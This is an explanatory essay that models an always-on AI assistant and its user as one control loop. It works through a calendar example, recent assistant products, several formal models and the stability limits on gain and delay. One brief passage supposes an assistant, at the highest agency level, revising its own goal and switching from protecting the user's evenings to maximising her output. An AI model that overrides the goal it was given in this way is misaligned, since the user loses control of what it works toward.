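# Assistant and User as One Closed-Loop Control System

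## Feedback loops and always-on assistants

An always-on AI assistant runs continuously, remembers its user, and can act without a prompt. When it acts on the user's affairs, the user reacts, and the reaction shapes what the assistant does next, so the two form a feedback loop. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with self-correcting systems, can help work out how such a loop will behave.

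Suppose an assistant manages a calendar overnight. It finds an email from a colleague who wants to meet on Thursday, books 8:30, and pushes a dentist's appointment back a week to make room. When the user wakes at seven, she moves the meeting to ten and restores the dentist's appointment. The next night the assistant works from the calendar as she left it and from a note in its memory that she dislikes early meetings, so it books later times. After a week or two of finding little to fix, she checks less closely, and the assistant receives corrections for fewer of its mistakes.

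The assistant's bookings and her edits depend on each other, so neither party alone determines how this calendar ends up. Testing the assistant by itself, even on a thousand scheduling tasks, would not show whether the two of them would settle on a calendar she likes or keep undoing each other's work.

### The vocabulary of a thermostat

Engineers often introduce feedback with a thermostat, and this example provides most of the terms for analysing the calendar. A heater on a timer runs for an hour every morning whether the room is freezing or already warm. This is an open loop because the heater's output has no effect on its next input. A thermostat closes the loop by turning the heater on or off according to the room's temperature. The heater changes that temperature, so its output affects its next input.

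The setpoint is the value a controller tries to reach, such as 20°C on a thermostat's dial. The error is the setpoint minus the measured value, so a room at 18°C has an error of 2 degrees. A disturbance is anything outside the thermostat's control that changes the temperature, such as an open window or six dinner guests. The thermostat can work without measuring these disturbances because it corrects the error whatever the cause, which is the main reason feedback is so useful.

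The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will develop. Air temperature may be enough to describe the state of a thin-walled shed, but the state of a stone house also includes the wall temperature, even though no sensor measures it. Two rooms with air at 18°C will change differently if one has warm walls and the other cold ones. In the calendar case, the assistant's memory and the user's trust are likewise part of the state, so the same Thursday can lead to quite different Fridays depending on them.

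Gain is how large a correction a controller makes for an error of a given size. Most household thermostats only switch on and off, but a more precise one could adjust how much it heats or cools a room each hour. Suppose it is set to 20°C and the room, which otherwise holds its temperature perfectly, is at 18°C. With a gain of 0.5, the thermostat corrects half the error each hour, so the room warms to 19°C, then 19.5°C, then 19.75°C, approaching 20°C. With a gain of 1, it corrects the whole error in the first hour and the room stays at 20°C.

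Delay is the time between an error arising and the correction taking effect. If the gain stays at 1 but the controller uses a reading that is an hour old, the room still goes from 18 to 20 degrees in the first hour. The controller then still reads 18, so it adds another 2 degrees. The room reaches 22, stays there an hour, drops to 20 and then 18, stays there an hour, and starts over. Without the delay, the same gain would correct the error perfectly, but with it the temperature keeps swinging indefinitely. Calendar corrections are delayed too. A booking made at two in the morning isn't corrected before seven, and some mistakes only surface on the Thursday.

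All of this is negative feedback, which means that the correction opposes the error. If the heater were wired to run when the room is too warm, the feedback would be positive, because each deviation would cause a larger one, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The calendar could produce either kind of feedback. If the user moves early meetings and the assistant then books fewer of them, the feedback is negative. It is positive, at least until she loses patience, if she attends reluctantly and the assistant books more early meetings because it treats her attendance as evidence that she likes them.

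### What makes an assistant always-on

A single question and answer leaves the loop mostly open, because the chatbot doesn't learn what effect its answer had on the user's life unless she comes back and reports it. The loop isn't fully open, since users can ask follow-up questions and developers use people's ratings to train later models, though feedback from ratings is slow and collective. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) described the limitation of asking and answering, which "always puts the burden on you for the next step." Pulse went further by having ChatGPT do research unasked and letting users tell it what they found useful. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, writing for OpenAI, promised that Pulse would learn a user's goals over time and that feedback would shape what it does.

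Running continuously closes the loop further, because the assistant encounters the results of its own earlier actions. The calendar it opens on Wednesday night contains Tuesday night's bookings, with the user's edits. It also acts unprompted, whereas a chatbot waits for someone to type. Even an assistant with no memory would be in a closed loop, because it would see the edits in the calendar. With memory, an edit also changes how the assistant handles other meetings on later nights, so the user's corrections alter the controller as well as the thing it controls.

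Three large companies released assistants of this kind in 2026. Google announced Gemini Spark in May. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the laptop or locks the phone. Users can give it recurring tasks and triggers, and Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails." For the Australian launch in July, Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) suggested a prompt similar to the overnight calendar. Every Friday at 8 a.m., Spark looks for local events, and if it highly recommends one to three of them, it adds them to the user's calendar. Google's examples of high-stakes actions don't include calendar entries, so the user presumably corrects them after Spark has added them.

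Meta followed in the United States on 8 September with Muse. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas." Muse keeps working after people close the app, and returns when something changes or when it needs approval for an email or a purchase. According to the announcement, Muse can also act on details that a person mentioned only once, and the person can tell it to forget specific things. A second agent, the Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and the user gets an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do.

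OpenAI launched its version, dots, on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents," and the Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot can work toward the user's goals 24 hours a day while learning continuously from feedback. According to *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, and the user chooses what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts.

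In control terms, the goal a user gives one of these products is the setpoint, and the approval rules limit the assistant's authority, the largest correction a controller is able or allowed to make. A list of features is not enough to tell how the loop behaves, which also depends on how often users correct their assistants, how long they take to do it, and how much a single correction changes what the assistant does later.

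### When to act unprompted

In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) thinks that acting unprompted is the feature that will make this generation of assistants succeed where Siri and Alexa did not. He also warns that an assistant that speaks up too often annoys people until they switch it off. Assistants therefore need a rule for when to speak up.

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of research on always-on assistants, organises the field around the rule that an assistant should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *B* its value to her if she does, and *C* the cost of interrupting her. The assistant should act when *pB* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*B*.

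Suppose, for illustration, that a better meeting time would save the user 30 minutes and an alert takes 3 minutes of her attention. The assistant should then alert her once *p* passes 10%. If she is in the middle of giving a talk, the same alert might be as bad as losing 20 minutes, and the threshold rises to two thirds. An assistant that rebooks the meeting silently doesn't interrupt her, but the calculation then has to include the harm from a wrong guess, which she may not discover until she turns up on the wrong day.

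*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a paper on agents in group chats, traces the idea behind these products to Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's prototype at Microsoft, LookOut, was a calendar assistant that scanned incoming email for meeting requests and decided whether to schedule the meeting, ask first, or leave the user alone.

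An finds that two bodies of research have developed almost without citing each other. Work on interruptibility from 1999 to 2017 rigorously studied the downsides of interrupting people, but no program at the time could do much with the findings. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can, but their developers have rediscovered the downsides only one at a time, such as false alarms, mental load, social awkwardness or computing expense.

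Measurement is the harder problem. Mobile health researchers can randomise when an app prompts people and then check a validated short-term outcome, such as how far they walk in the next half hour. An points out that open-ended assistance has no such outcome, so developers have no shared, validated reward for training an assistant's timing. The survey proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruption, and a trial scoring on 131.5 hours of labels distinguished between the reference policies. That is a reasonable check on the metrics, but it can't supply the missing outcome. *When Should AI Chime In?* holds the content of a contribution fixed, varies its timing, and compares that timing with the judgments of people in the conversation.

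Even with accurate readings, the rule considers each decision separately, but in a closed loop tonight's intervention changes the quantities that go into tomorrow's decision. A user who has dismissed ten alerts reads the eleventh less carefully, which lowers *B*. An assistant that counts her silence as consent will raise its estimate of *p* without having learned anything. The thermostat with the stale reading made the right correction for that reading every hour, yet the room kept swinging between 18 and 22 degrees indefinitely.

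### From cybernetics to supervisory control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of such loops in *Cybernetics* (1948), from the Greek word for a steersman. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which meant accounting for the pilot's evasions and the gunner's corrections as well as the machinery. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever show the oscillation that excessive feedback causes in machines. He pointed them to patients with injuries to the cerebellum, whose hands swing wider and wider as they reach for a glass. Also in 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four units that each acted on the other three. Whenever a unit strayed outside its limits, a switch changed its settings at random, until all four came to rest together. Ashby argued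 that stability is a property of the whole assembly and can't be found by inspecting one unit. Under his later law of requisite variety, a regulator's range of responses limits what it can hold steady.

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William T. Powers applied control theory to people, arguing that they act to keep what they perceive close to an internal reference value. A driver in a gusty crosswind constantly moves the wheel to keep the view of the lane steady, and someone who watched only the driver's hands would have trouble telling what the driver was trying to do. In Powers's account, the user with the calendar is also a controller, who has a setpoint in her head and makes edits to reach it, so she can come into conflict with another controller acting on the same quantity. Today's products most resemble supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer goals and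 limits, the computer closes its own fast loop around the task, and the person monitors it and occasionally steps in. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Ferrell developed the idea in the 1960s for remote manipulators, where the signal delay was long enough that operators fell into making a small move and waiting to see the result.

Supervisory control, in its simplest form, takes the human's goals as fixed. That assumption is harder to maintain with an always-on assistant, which estimates what the user wants, revises the estimate from her reactions, and influences what she sees and perhaps what she comes to want. How strong and how late can corrections be before the two no longer settle into a stable pattern, and does the answer change when both are learning? Can a user and an assistant that tends to agree lead each other into beliefs that the evidence doesn't support? If the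 two aim at different values, where does the calendar end up, and what happens when the aims themselves change? What can each side learn about the other, and what can each still change? The answers determine whether the user is meaningfully in charge or only receives requests for approval. Answering any of these questions requires first describing the assistant and the user as a single system, with one state and a rule that updates it each day.

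## Writing assistant and user as one system

To predict how the calendar will develop, an analyst has to choose which quantities to track and work out how each depends on the others one step earlier. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, do this for people and AI systems in general. At each step *t* they track the state of the world *x*ₜ, the user's preferences *θ*ₜ, and the user's beliefs about the world *b*ₜ. The AI influences all of these through its action *a*ₜ and through the interaction structure *m*ₜ, which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. The next state follows the rule

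(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

where the symbol ~ means that the rule gives probabilities for the next state and not one certain outcome.

In the calendar example, *x* contains the bookings, *θ* contains the user's wish to keep the dentist's appointment and avoid early meetings, and *b* is what she thinks her week looks like. If the assistant moves a meeting at two in the morning, *x* changes, but *b* stays the same until she opens the calendar. The assistant can't see *θ* or *b*, so it has to infer them from her edits, feedback and messages.

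Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by reward, usually treats a person's preferences as a fixed score to maximise, outside the system. Kanwal and Tran make these preferences part of the system's state, so the assistant's actions can change them. Carroll and colleagues had already built decision models in which the reward changes over time. Kanwal and Tran add to this by dividing preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and they propose limits on how far an AI may shift them.

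They keep *a* and *m* apart because the AI's learned policy determines *a*, while designers and institutions determine *m*. Suppose two versions of a product book the same 8:30 meeting. One sends a notice with an undo button, and the other lists the change in a Friday digest. The action is identical, but users of the digest find out later and probably make fewer corrections. A developer who took their silence for satisfaction and retrained the model on it would be changing the policy, when the difference came from *m*. The separation isn't perfect, since an assistant that writes its own notifications also determines some of *m*.

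The equation has no separate term for what the user does, so her edits are only implicit in the step from one state to the next. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) includes them explicitly, in a rule where a person's next state depends on the present state, the agent's action, the user's own action and outside influences. Kanwal and Tran's state also doesn't list the assistant's memory, which the state of an always-on assistant needs to include.

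How much detail to include about the user is a matter of judgement. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) separates what a person can do, how they depend on AI, and how much work they actually hand over. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, list six components: competence, judgement, reliance, motivation or self-monitoring, bias, and agency. They offer these as options to choose from, not as a universal psychology. A reasonable rule is to include a component in the state if two users who differ only in that component would go on to behave differently.

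### Three other formulations

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, start from a physical system, such as a vehicle, with an AI agent in its feedback loop. The state in their model includes the physical system, the agent's memory, the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow that connects its components, and the goal. They define agency as "runtime decision authority" over the last four, meaning which of them the AI can change while it is running. Authority here means power over the controller's design, not the limit on the size of its corrections. A household thermostat is autonomous because it can run unattended for years, but it has no agency in this sense because it can't change its own rule.

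Eslami and Yu distinguish five levels. In the calendar example, an assistant at level 1 follows a fixed booking rule. At level 2 it remembers and adapts, for instance by learning how late her meetings should start. At level 3 it can also switch between ready-made strategies, such as rebooking silently and asking first. At level 4 it can rearrange its own workflow, perhaps by adding a check on travel times before each booking. At level 5 it can revise the goal, so an assistant set up to protect her evenings might switch to maximising her output.

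The paper derives conditions under which a loop with several of these changes at once remains stable. But it treats human input as exogenous, meaning that the input does not depend on what the AI did before. That may be acceptable for a vehicle that gets an occasional instruction, but it leaves out half of the calendar loop, the effect of the assistant's actions on the user's edits.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, put the user in the controller's seat. They describe a generative model as a set of processes nested inside each other, from the handling of single tokens (the fragments of text a model works with) up to whole exchanges with the world. They call this outermost level the interaction axis and write it as

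*a*ₙ = Φ(*c*ₙ),  *c*ₙ₊₁ = ψ(*c*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *ι*ₙ),  *ζ*ₙ = Γ(*a*ₙ).

Here *c* is the context, all the input available to the model at exchange *n*. The model Φ turns the context into an action *a*. The user then adds an intervention *ι*, such as a new prompt, and the rule ψ combines the old context, the action and the intervention into the next context. The readout Γ extracts from the action the feature *ζ* that the user cares about.

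The user can act only through *ι* and observe only *ζ*. Engineers call this output feedback, as opposed to state feedback, where the controller can read the whole state. The woman with the calendar sees a meeting at 8:30 and can drag it to ten or type a complaint. She can't see or directly change what led the assistant to choose 8:30.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) presents a model without equations. Of the four models, it treats the person and the machine most equally, giving both the same three functions. An input function works out the current situation, a reference function compares it with what it should be, and an output function acts on the difference. When a person and a machine share a task, each can supply what the other lacks. In the paper's example from emergency care, an algorithm uses health data to predict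 the resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need more.

The two references can differ as long as the parties' aims and methods don't contradict each other, a condition called reference consonance. For example, one party may think in terms of the length of a trip and the other in terms of the arrival time. The pair must also have enough correct information between them, and each must be able to act usefully on the result. These three conditions help diagnose an overfull calendar. The assistant may not know about the school run, may be aiming for too many hours, or may lack permission to move a meeting, and each problem needs a different correction. Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework, and it is still unclear whether it predicts users' behaviour better than existing measures.

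### Where to draw the boundary

The four formulations differ most in where they put the user.

| Formulation | What it tracks | Place of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and Tran | World, preferences, beliefs | Part of what the AI's actions change |
| Eslami and Yu | Physical system, agent's memory, controller settings, goal | Outside, as a source of inputs |
| Amo Alonso and Pavone | Context of the exchange | Controller of the AI |
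| Schrills and Franke | Inputs, references and outputs of both parties | One of two controllers on a shared task |

None of these placements is wrong. Amo Alonso and Pavone reverse the roles within one framework. In a conversation, the human tries to control the model, whereas a software agent tries to control its environment. An always-on assistant is both controlled and controlling in the same week, because the user steers it with her edits while its bookings and reminders shape what she does.

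What counts as an input depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If it encloses only the assistant, the user's edits are inputs, and the analyst would naturally ask whether she can steer the assistant. If it encloses only the user, the assistant's bookings are inputs, and the analyst would ask how they affect her habits. To find out whether the pair will settle or become unstable, the analyst has to enclose both, so that the edits and bookings are internal links in one system. *Cognition spaces* (2026) treats human-AI pairs in general this way, as composites with no fixed boundaries between the parties, whose behaviour and stability come from the interaction.

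Even the wide boundary leaves much outside, including disturbances such as a manager's Friday evening invitations and the company's updates to the model. It also makes it easy to forget the user's interests. A pair that settles smoothly at 48 hours of work a week is a well-behaved system, even if the user wanted to work 40.

### Minutes, weeks and months

The quantities in the joint state change at very different speeds. The fastest loop is a single task. *Human-AI Agent Interaction as a Neuroplastic Training Environment* (2026) describes it as a cycle of request, result, appraisal and revision, which can repeat many times within minutes. The overnight calendar loop runs about once a day. Beliefs and habits, such as how closely she checks the bookings, typically shift over weeks. Skills and values take months or longer, and so does retraining, in which a developer uses people's feedback to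 change the model. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes such feedback as a closed-loop signal. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's hierarchy, updating a model's weights is the slowest loop.

These assignments are rough. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Beliefs were measured immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. The personalised dialogue initially reduced misconceptions more than a textbook refutation did, and both still showed a larger reduction than a neutral conversation at two months. A belief can therefore change in one sitting and stay changed for months. Preferences also span the whole range of timescales, since hunger can alter what someone wants within the hour, while their values may hardly change in a decade.

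Separating the time scales makes the mathematics manageable. An analyst can hold the slow quantities constant while studying the fast loop, and assume the fast loop has settled while studying the slow quantities. Someone modelling a stone house can treat the wall temperature as constant over ten minutes, and ignore individual clicks of the thermostat over a whole winter. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses this method with machine capability as the fast quantity and human cognitive change as the slow one. Retraining can still be called slow, because a change that takes months is slow compared with a night's bookings, even though it is fast compared with a change in how people think.

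The method becomes unreliable when slow and fast changes mix, and always-on assistants mix them in at least two ways. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a design in which a fast loop and a slow learning loop read and write the same store of knowledge about each person. In a calendar with such a store, one accidental edit could become a note that affects bookings for weeks. Retraining also mixes them, because the developer may collect feedback for months but release the new model in a single day, abruptly changing the assistant's gains.

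### A calendar in one line

A much smaller model is enough for many of the questions about the pair. Let *x* be the number of working hours per week in the user's calendar. She wants 40. The assistant aims at 50, perhaps because it learned her habits during a busy quarter. In each round, both of them correct part of the difference between the calendar and their own setpoint:

next *x* = *x* + *kH*(40 − *x*) + *kA*(50 − *x*)

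The human's gain is *kH* and the assistant's is *kA*. For the overnight calendar, a round is one day, since a day's edits can change the plan for the whole week. If the calendar is at 44 hours, with *kH* = 0.3 and *kA* = 0.1, the human removes 30% of the 4 hours above her target, which is 1.2 hours, and the assistant adds 10% of the 6 hours below its target, which is 0.6 hours. The next value is 43.4 hours.

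The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study, and the equation is far simpler than the formulations above. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, it reduces the world to one number and the user's preferences to another, which never changes. It leaves out her beliefs because it assumes that she reads the calendar correctly. The assistant's action *a* is the term *kA*(50 − *x*). The interaction structure *m* has no symbol in the equation, but it affects *kH*, because a user who gets a clear notice of each change will probably correct more than one who has to look for it.

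The equation also has both parties react to the same reading, whereas the real assistant books at night and the user edits in the morning. If the assistant went first, the calendar would rise to 44.6, and her 30% correction would bring it down to 43.22 instead of the 43.4 that the equation gives. The difference is minor with gains this small, but it grows as they do. The equation also omits delay, limits on either side's authority, and a manager sending invitations, each of which can be added when a question requires it.

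### Can people be modelled this way?

The most serious objection is that the user may have no fixed preference for 40 hours. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of research showing that preferences have several layers, change over time, and partly form when someone asks about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A user might well name 35 hours on a Sunday evening and 45 in the week of a deadline.

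Part of the reply is that a setpoint can describe what someone does without being a number in their head. If she regularly trims her calendar when it goes much above 40 hours and fills it when it falls much below, then 40 is a fair summary, and a range from 38 to 42 would work too. A setpoint that drifts over months can be modeled as another state variable with its own rule, and treated as fixed in analyses of a few days. But the reply fails if the assistant's question creates the preference. If it asks "Shall I find you a few more productive hours?" and she finds that she would like some, there was no earlier setpoint for it to respect or override, so there is no clear answer to whose goal won. The calendar would still show whether the hours settle.

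Although people talk to assistants in words, the model needs a number only for the quantity that someone wants to control, such as hours in a calendar. In an example from Amo Alonso and Pavone, that quantity is a measurable property of the text itself, its formality. A single number does lose information, though. A user might make the same one-hour edit while saying "Not this week, my mother is visiting" or "never do this again", and a sensible assistant should respond to them differently. Eslami and Yu include a term for the ambiguity of language in their model but set it to zero and leave it for later work, so their results don't cover misunderstandings.

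One number can also hide changes in opposite directions. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students, some of whom practised diagnosis with a simulated AI that was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one difficult type. When those students later worked alone, they were slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right, but they repeated its error on others. An average score would have combined the benefit and the harm. A single shifted threshold for calling a case positive could explain both effects, so the experiment doesn't prove that two separate things changed in the students, but it does show that one outcome measure can be too few. The calendar has the same weakness, because *x* is 43 hours whether or not the weekend is free.

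People's responses also vary too much for *kH* to be constant. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examined whether people revised their beliefs in response to feedback from an AI over several tasks. The analysis identified no task without updating for 125 participants (52.1%), exactly one for another 18.8%, and more than one for the rest. Evidently, the same person can respond to feedback in one task and not in the next. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues state that their transition rule for the person need not be linear, constant over time or deterministic. In the calendar model, *kH* can vary at random or lie anywhere between, say, 0.1 and 0.5, and the analyst can check which results hold across the whole range. This approach gives up precise forecasts for one user, but the equation could not provide those anyway.

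From the AI side, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) also object, in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, that systems theory developed around explicit equations, while a neural network's behaviour is implicit in what it learned from data. They think terms such as stability need reinterpreting before they apply to AI in general. The calendar model avoids much of this difficulty because it describes the effect on one measured quantity, not the network behind it. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that engineers never fully worked out a jet engine analytically either, but measured a few important quantities and corrected those. This is a fair precedent, although an AI assistant, unlike a jet engine, can reinterpret its instructions.

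Some conclusions hold even if the gains are unknown and the corrections aren't proportional to the error. Suppose only that she removes hours above 40 and adds them below, and that the assistant does the same around 50. Below 40 both add hours, and above 50 both remove them. The calendar can rest only where their corrections cancel, so any resting point lies between 40 and 50, and neither party reaches its target unless the other stops correcting. If her gain varies from day to day, there may be no exact resting point, but when the calendar is outside that range, neither party pushes it further away. The gains and delays determine where in the range it rests, how quickly it gets there, and whether it overshoots and oscillates instead.

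A crude model does have to get the directions right, and for slower quantities they can be hard to establish. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reduces the pair to two equations, one for human capability *H* and one for the share of work *D* that people delegate to AI. The first is

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

where *α* is the rate of learning, *β* the rate of forgetting, and *ε* a small constant. People learn from the work they still do and forget in proportion to what they hand over, so more delegation always means less capability or slower growth in it. That is an assumption of the model, and the experiments that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues review don't all agree with it. In one, unrestricted AI help during maths practice seemed to lower later performance without AI, though that result is statistically fragile, while a tutor designed to guide students produced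 no detectable difference. In another, people who had practised writing with AI wrote better without it afterwards. The effect of handing over work evidently depends on how the assistant helps, so a model of skill needs *m* in it even when a model of next week's calendar can do without.

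## Stability: how strong and how late corrections can be

Whether the user and the assistant settle on a calendar depends mainly on their combined gain and the delay in their corrections. The one-line calendar model gives exact limits for both.

### What counts as stable

Stability concerns what a system does after something disturbs it. *On the solutions of a second-order difference equations (2017)* gives the usual definition for equations in which each value depends on several earlier ones. A resting point is stable if the system stays within any chosen distance of it forever, provided that it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to that point. The thermostat that swings between 18 and 22 degrees meets the first condition but fails the second. A user would not want a calendar that kept swinging like that, so "stable" here means both bounded and convergent.

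Real disturbances keep arriving, so engineers also test whether bounded inputs lead to bounded outputs, as described in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Manual Control II*. Suppose a manager adds up to 2 hours of meetings every round, while the user and the assistant together remove 40% of any deviation from the resting point. The deviation can never grow past 5 hours, because at 5 hours they remove 2 hours a round, the most the manager can add.

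A stable loop can still have a bad resting point. With equal gains, the calendar rests at 45 hours, 5 more than the user wants, and it returns there after every holiday or crisis.

### Limits for the calendar

Let *K* = *kH* + *kA* be the combined gain, and let *e* be the calendar's deviation from its resting point. The calendar equation then reduces to

next *e* = (1 − *K*)*e*

The deviation shrinks if 1 − *K* is between −1 and 1, so the calendar settles when *K* is between 0 and 2. If *K* is at most 1, the calendar approaches the resting point from one side. If *K* is between 1 and 2, it overshoots in every round but lands closer each time. If *K* is above 2, it lands farther away each time.

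Two parties reach the limit of 2 if each corrects the whole error it sees, because both gains are then 1. Suppose her target is 40 hours and the assistant's is 50. At 50 hours, she removes 10 and the assistant does nothing. At 40 hours, the assistant adds 10 and she does nothing. The calendar alternates between 40 and 50 forever, although either party alone would reach its target in one round.

Now let a round be a week, and suppose both parties work from last week's total, perhaps because both rely on a weekly summary. The equation becomes

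*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *Ke*ₙ₋₁

We can solve it by looking for deviations that multiply by a fixed number *λ* every week, which gives *λ*² − *λ* + *K* = 0. *Dynamics of the complex rational delay recursive sequence (2016)* states that, in general, a resting point is asymptotically stable if every root *λ* has a size below 1. When *K* is positive but below ¼, both roots lie between 0 and 1. When *K* is above ¼, the two roots are complex, so the calendar oscillates, and each has size √*K*. The calendar therefore settles only when *K* is between 0 and 1. One week of delay has halved the upper limit on *K*. The thermostat with the hour-old reading had a gain of exactly 1, which is why its swings neither died down nor grew.

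Take *kH* = *kA* = 0.6, and start from two weeks at 50 hours:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 50 | 44 | 38 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| User and assistant | 50 | 44 | 38 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 40.0 | 32.2 |

Alone, she overshoots and then settles at 40. The assistant alone would settle at 50 in the same way, because with *K* = 0.6 the swings shrink by more than a fifth each week. Together they have *K* = 1.2, and the swings grow by about 9.5% each week (a factor of √1.2). By week 11 the calendar is at nearly 62 hours. The swings could not keep growing in a real calendar, because she would run out of meetings to delete or give up, so instability would more likely show up as a large swing that never ends.

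Longer delays tighten the limit further. If the figures are two weeks old, *K* has to stay below about 0.62, and if they are three weeks old, below about 0.45.

### Corrections already under way

The trouble in the table starts in week 2, when the summary still shows 50 hours, so the user removes 6 hours for an error she has already begun to correct. People make the same mistake in the beer game, an experiment in which four players run a supply chain from retailer to factory and their orders arrive only after a delay. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings (2026)* recounts John Sterman's finding that players don't fully count what they have ordered but not yet received, and so keep ordering. This contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand become large swings farther up the chain. According to the same paper, agents built on large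 language models (LLMs) also fail to count all their outstanding orders.

*MANGO Arena (2026)* tested three LLMs in a supply chain with disruptions. At the retailer, the variance of their orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard ordering formula. One agent ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The agents' stated reasoning suggested that they kept track of goods in transit but reacted in bursts, so the two papers disagree somewhat about the cause. The agents still met at least 94% of customer demand in every game. Someone who checked only whether demand was met would have missed most of the swings in orders, and a user who checks only whether tomorrow's meetings are in order could miss similar swings.

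Judging by the calendar model, it would help a lot if each party remembered its own latest correction. If each adjusts last week's total by that correction and corrects only the error that remains, with gains of 0.6 and the same week-old figures, the calendar goes from 50 to 44, 41.6, 44.2 and 46.7 hours and eventually settles at 45. Neither party needs to know what the other has done. This is a calculation in a toy model, and nobody has shown that an assistant with a log of its edits would use the log so consistently.

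LLM agents also don't have a fixed gain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management (2026)* reports that their decisions can vary between runs even when demand and the state of the supply chain are the same. A pair whose average *K* is just below the limit may therefore stay above it for several weeks in a row.

### A pilot and an aircraft as one controller

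Aviation engineers had to deal with two-party loops long before assistants existed. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, examined how one operator tracked a moving target through several kinds of controlled system. The operator behaved differently with each, but near the frequencies that matter for stability, the person and the machine together had nearly the same form every time. This is the crossover model:

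*Yₚ*(*jω*)*Y*𝒸(*jω*) = *ω*𝒸*e*^(−*jωτ*)/(*jω*)

Here *Yₚ* describes the pilot, *Y*𝒸 the machine, and *ω* the frequency of a signal going round the loop. Together they act as a gain *ω*𝒸, an integrator (the division by *jω*) and a delay *τ*. An integrator accumulates its input, as a calendar accumulates edits. The pilot and machine therefore reduce the error at a rate of *ω*𝒸 times the error *τ* seconds ago. Engineers call *ω*𝒸 the crossover frequency because the amplification of a signal on one trip round the open loop crosses 1 at that frequency. The pair largely cancel disturbances slower than this and barely affect faster ones.

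The person adjusts to the machine. If the machine already integrates its input, as when a stick position sets an aircraft's rate of roll, the pilot can push in proportion to the error. If the machine only scales its input, the pilot has to integrate the error. If the machine integrates twice, as with a spacecraft's attitude when its damping is off, the pilot has to anticipate by reacting to how fast the error is changing. Anticipating takes time, so the delay for McRuer and Krendel's operator was about 0.14 seconds with a machine that integrates once and 0.43 seconds with one that integrates twice.

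The limit on gain and delay follows from asking when the loop can sustain a steady oscillation. With no outside input, the error obeys

d*e*/d*t* = −*ω*𝒸*e*(*t* − *τ*)

If *e* = sin *ωt*, the left side is *ω* cos *ωt*. With a delay of a quarter of a cycle (*ωτ* = π/2), the right side is *ω*𝒸 cos *ωt*. The two sides match when *ω* = *ω*𝒸, so the oscillation keeps a constant size when *ω*𝒸*τ* = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if *ω*𝒸*τ* is smaller than this and grow if it is larger.

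*Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* (Hess, 1997) uses a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds. Their product is 0.4, well below the limit of 1.57. At the same crossover frequency, the loop would become unstable once the delay reached 0.79 seconds. The operator whose delay rose from 0.14 to 0.43 seconds would have to keep the crossover frequency below 3.7 radians per second instead of 11.2.

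The calendar limits follow nearly the same law. With figures three weeks old, the largest *K* is 0.445 per week. If we add half a week to the delay because corrections come in weekly steps, the product of *K* and the delay is 0.445 × 3.5, or 1.56.

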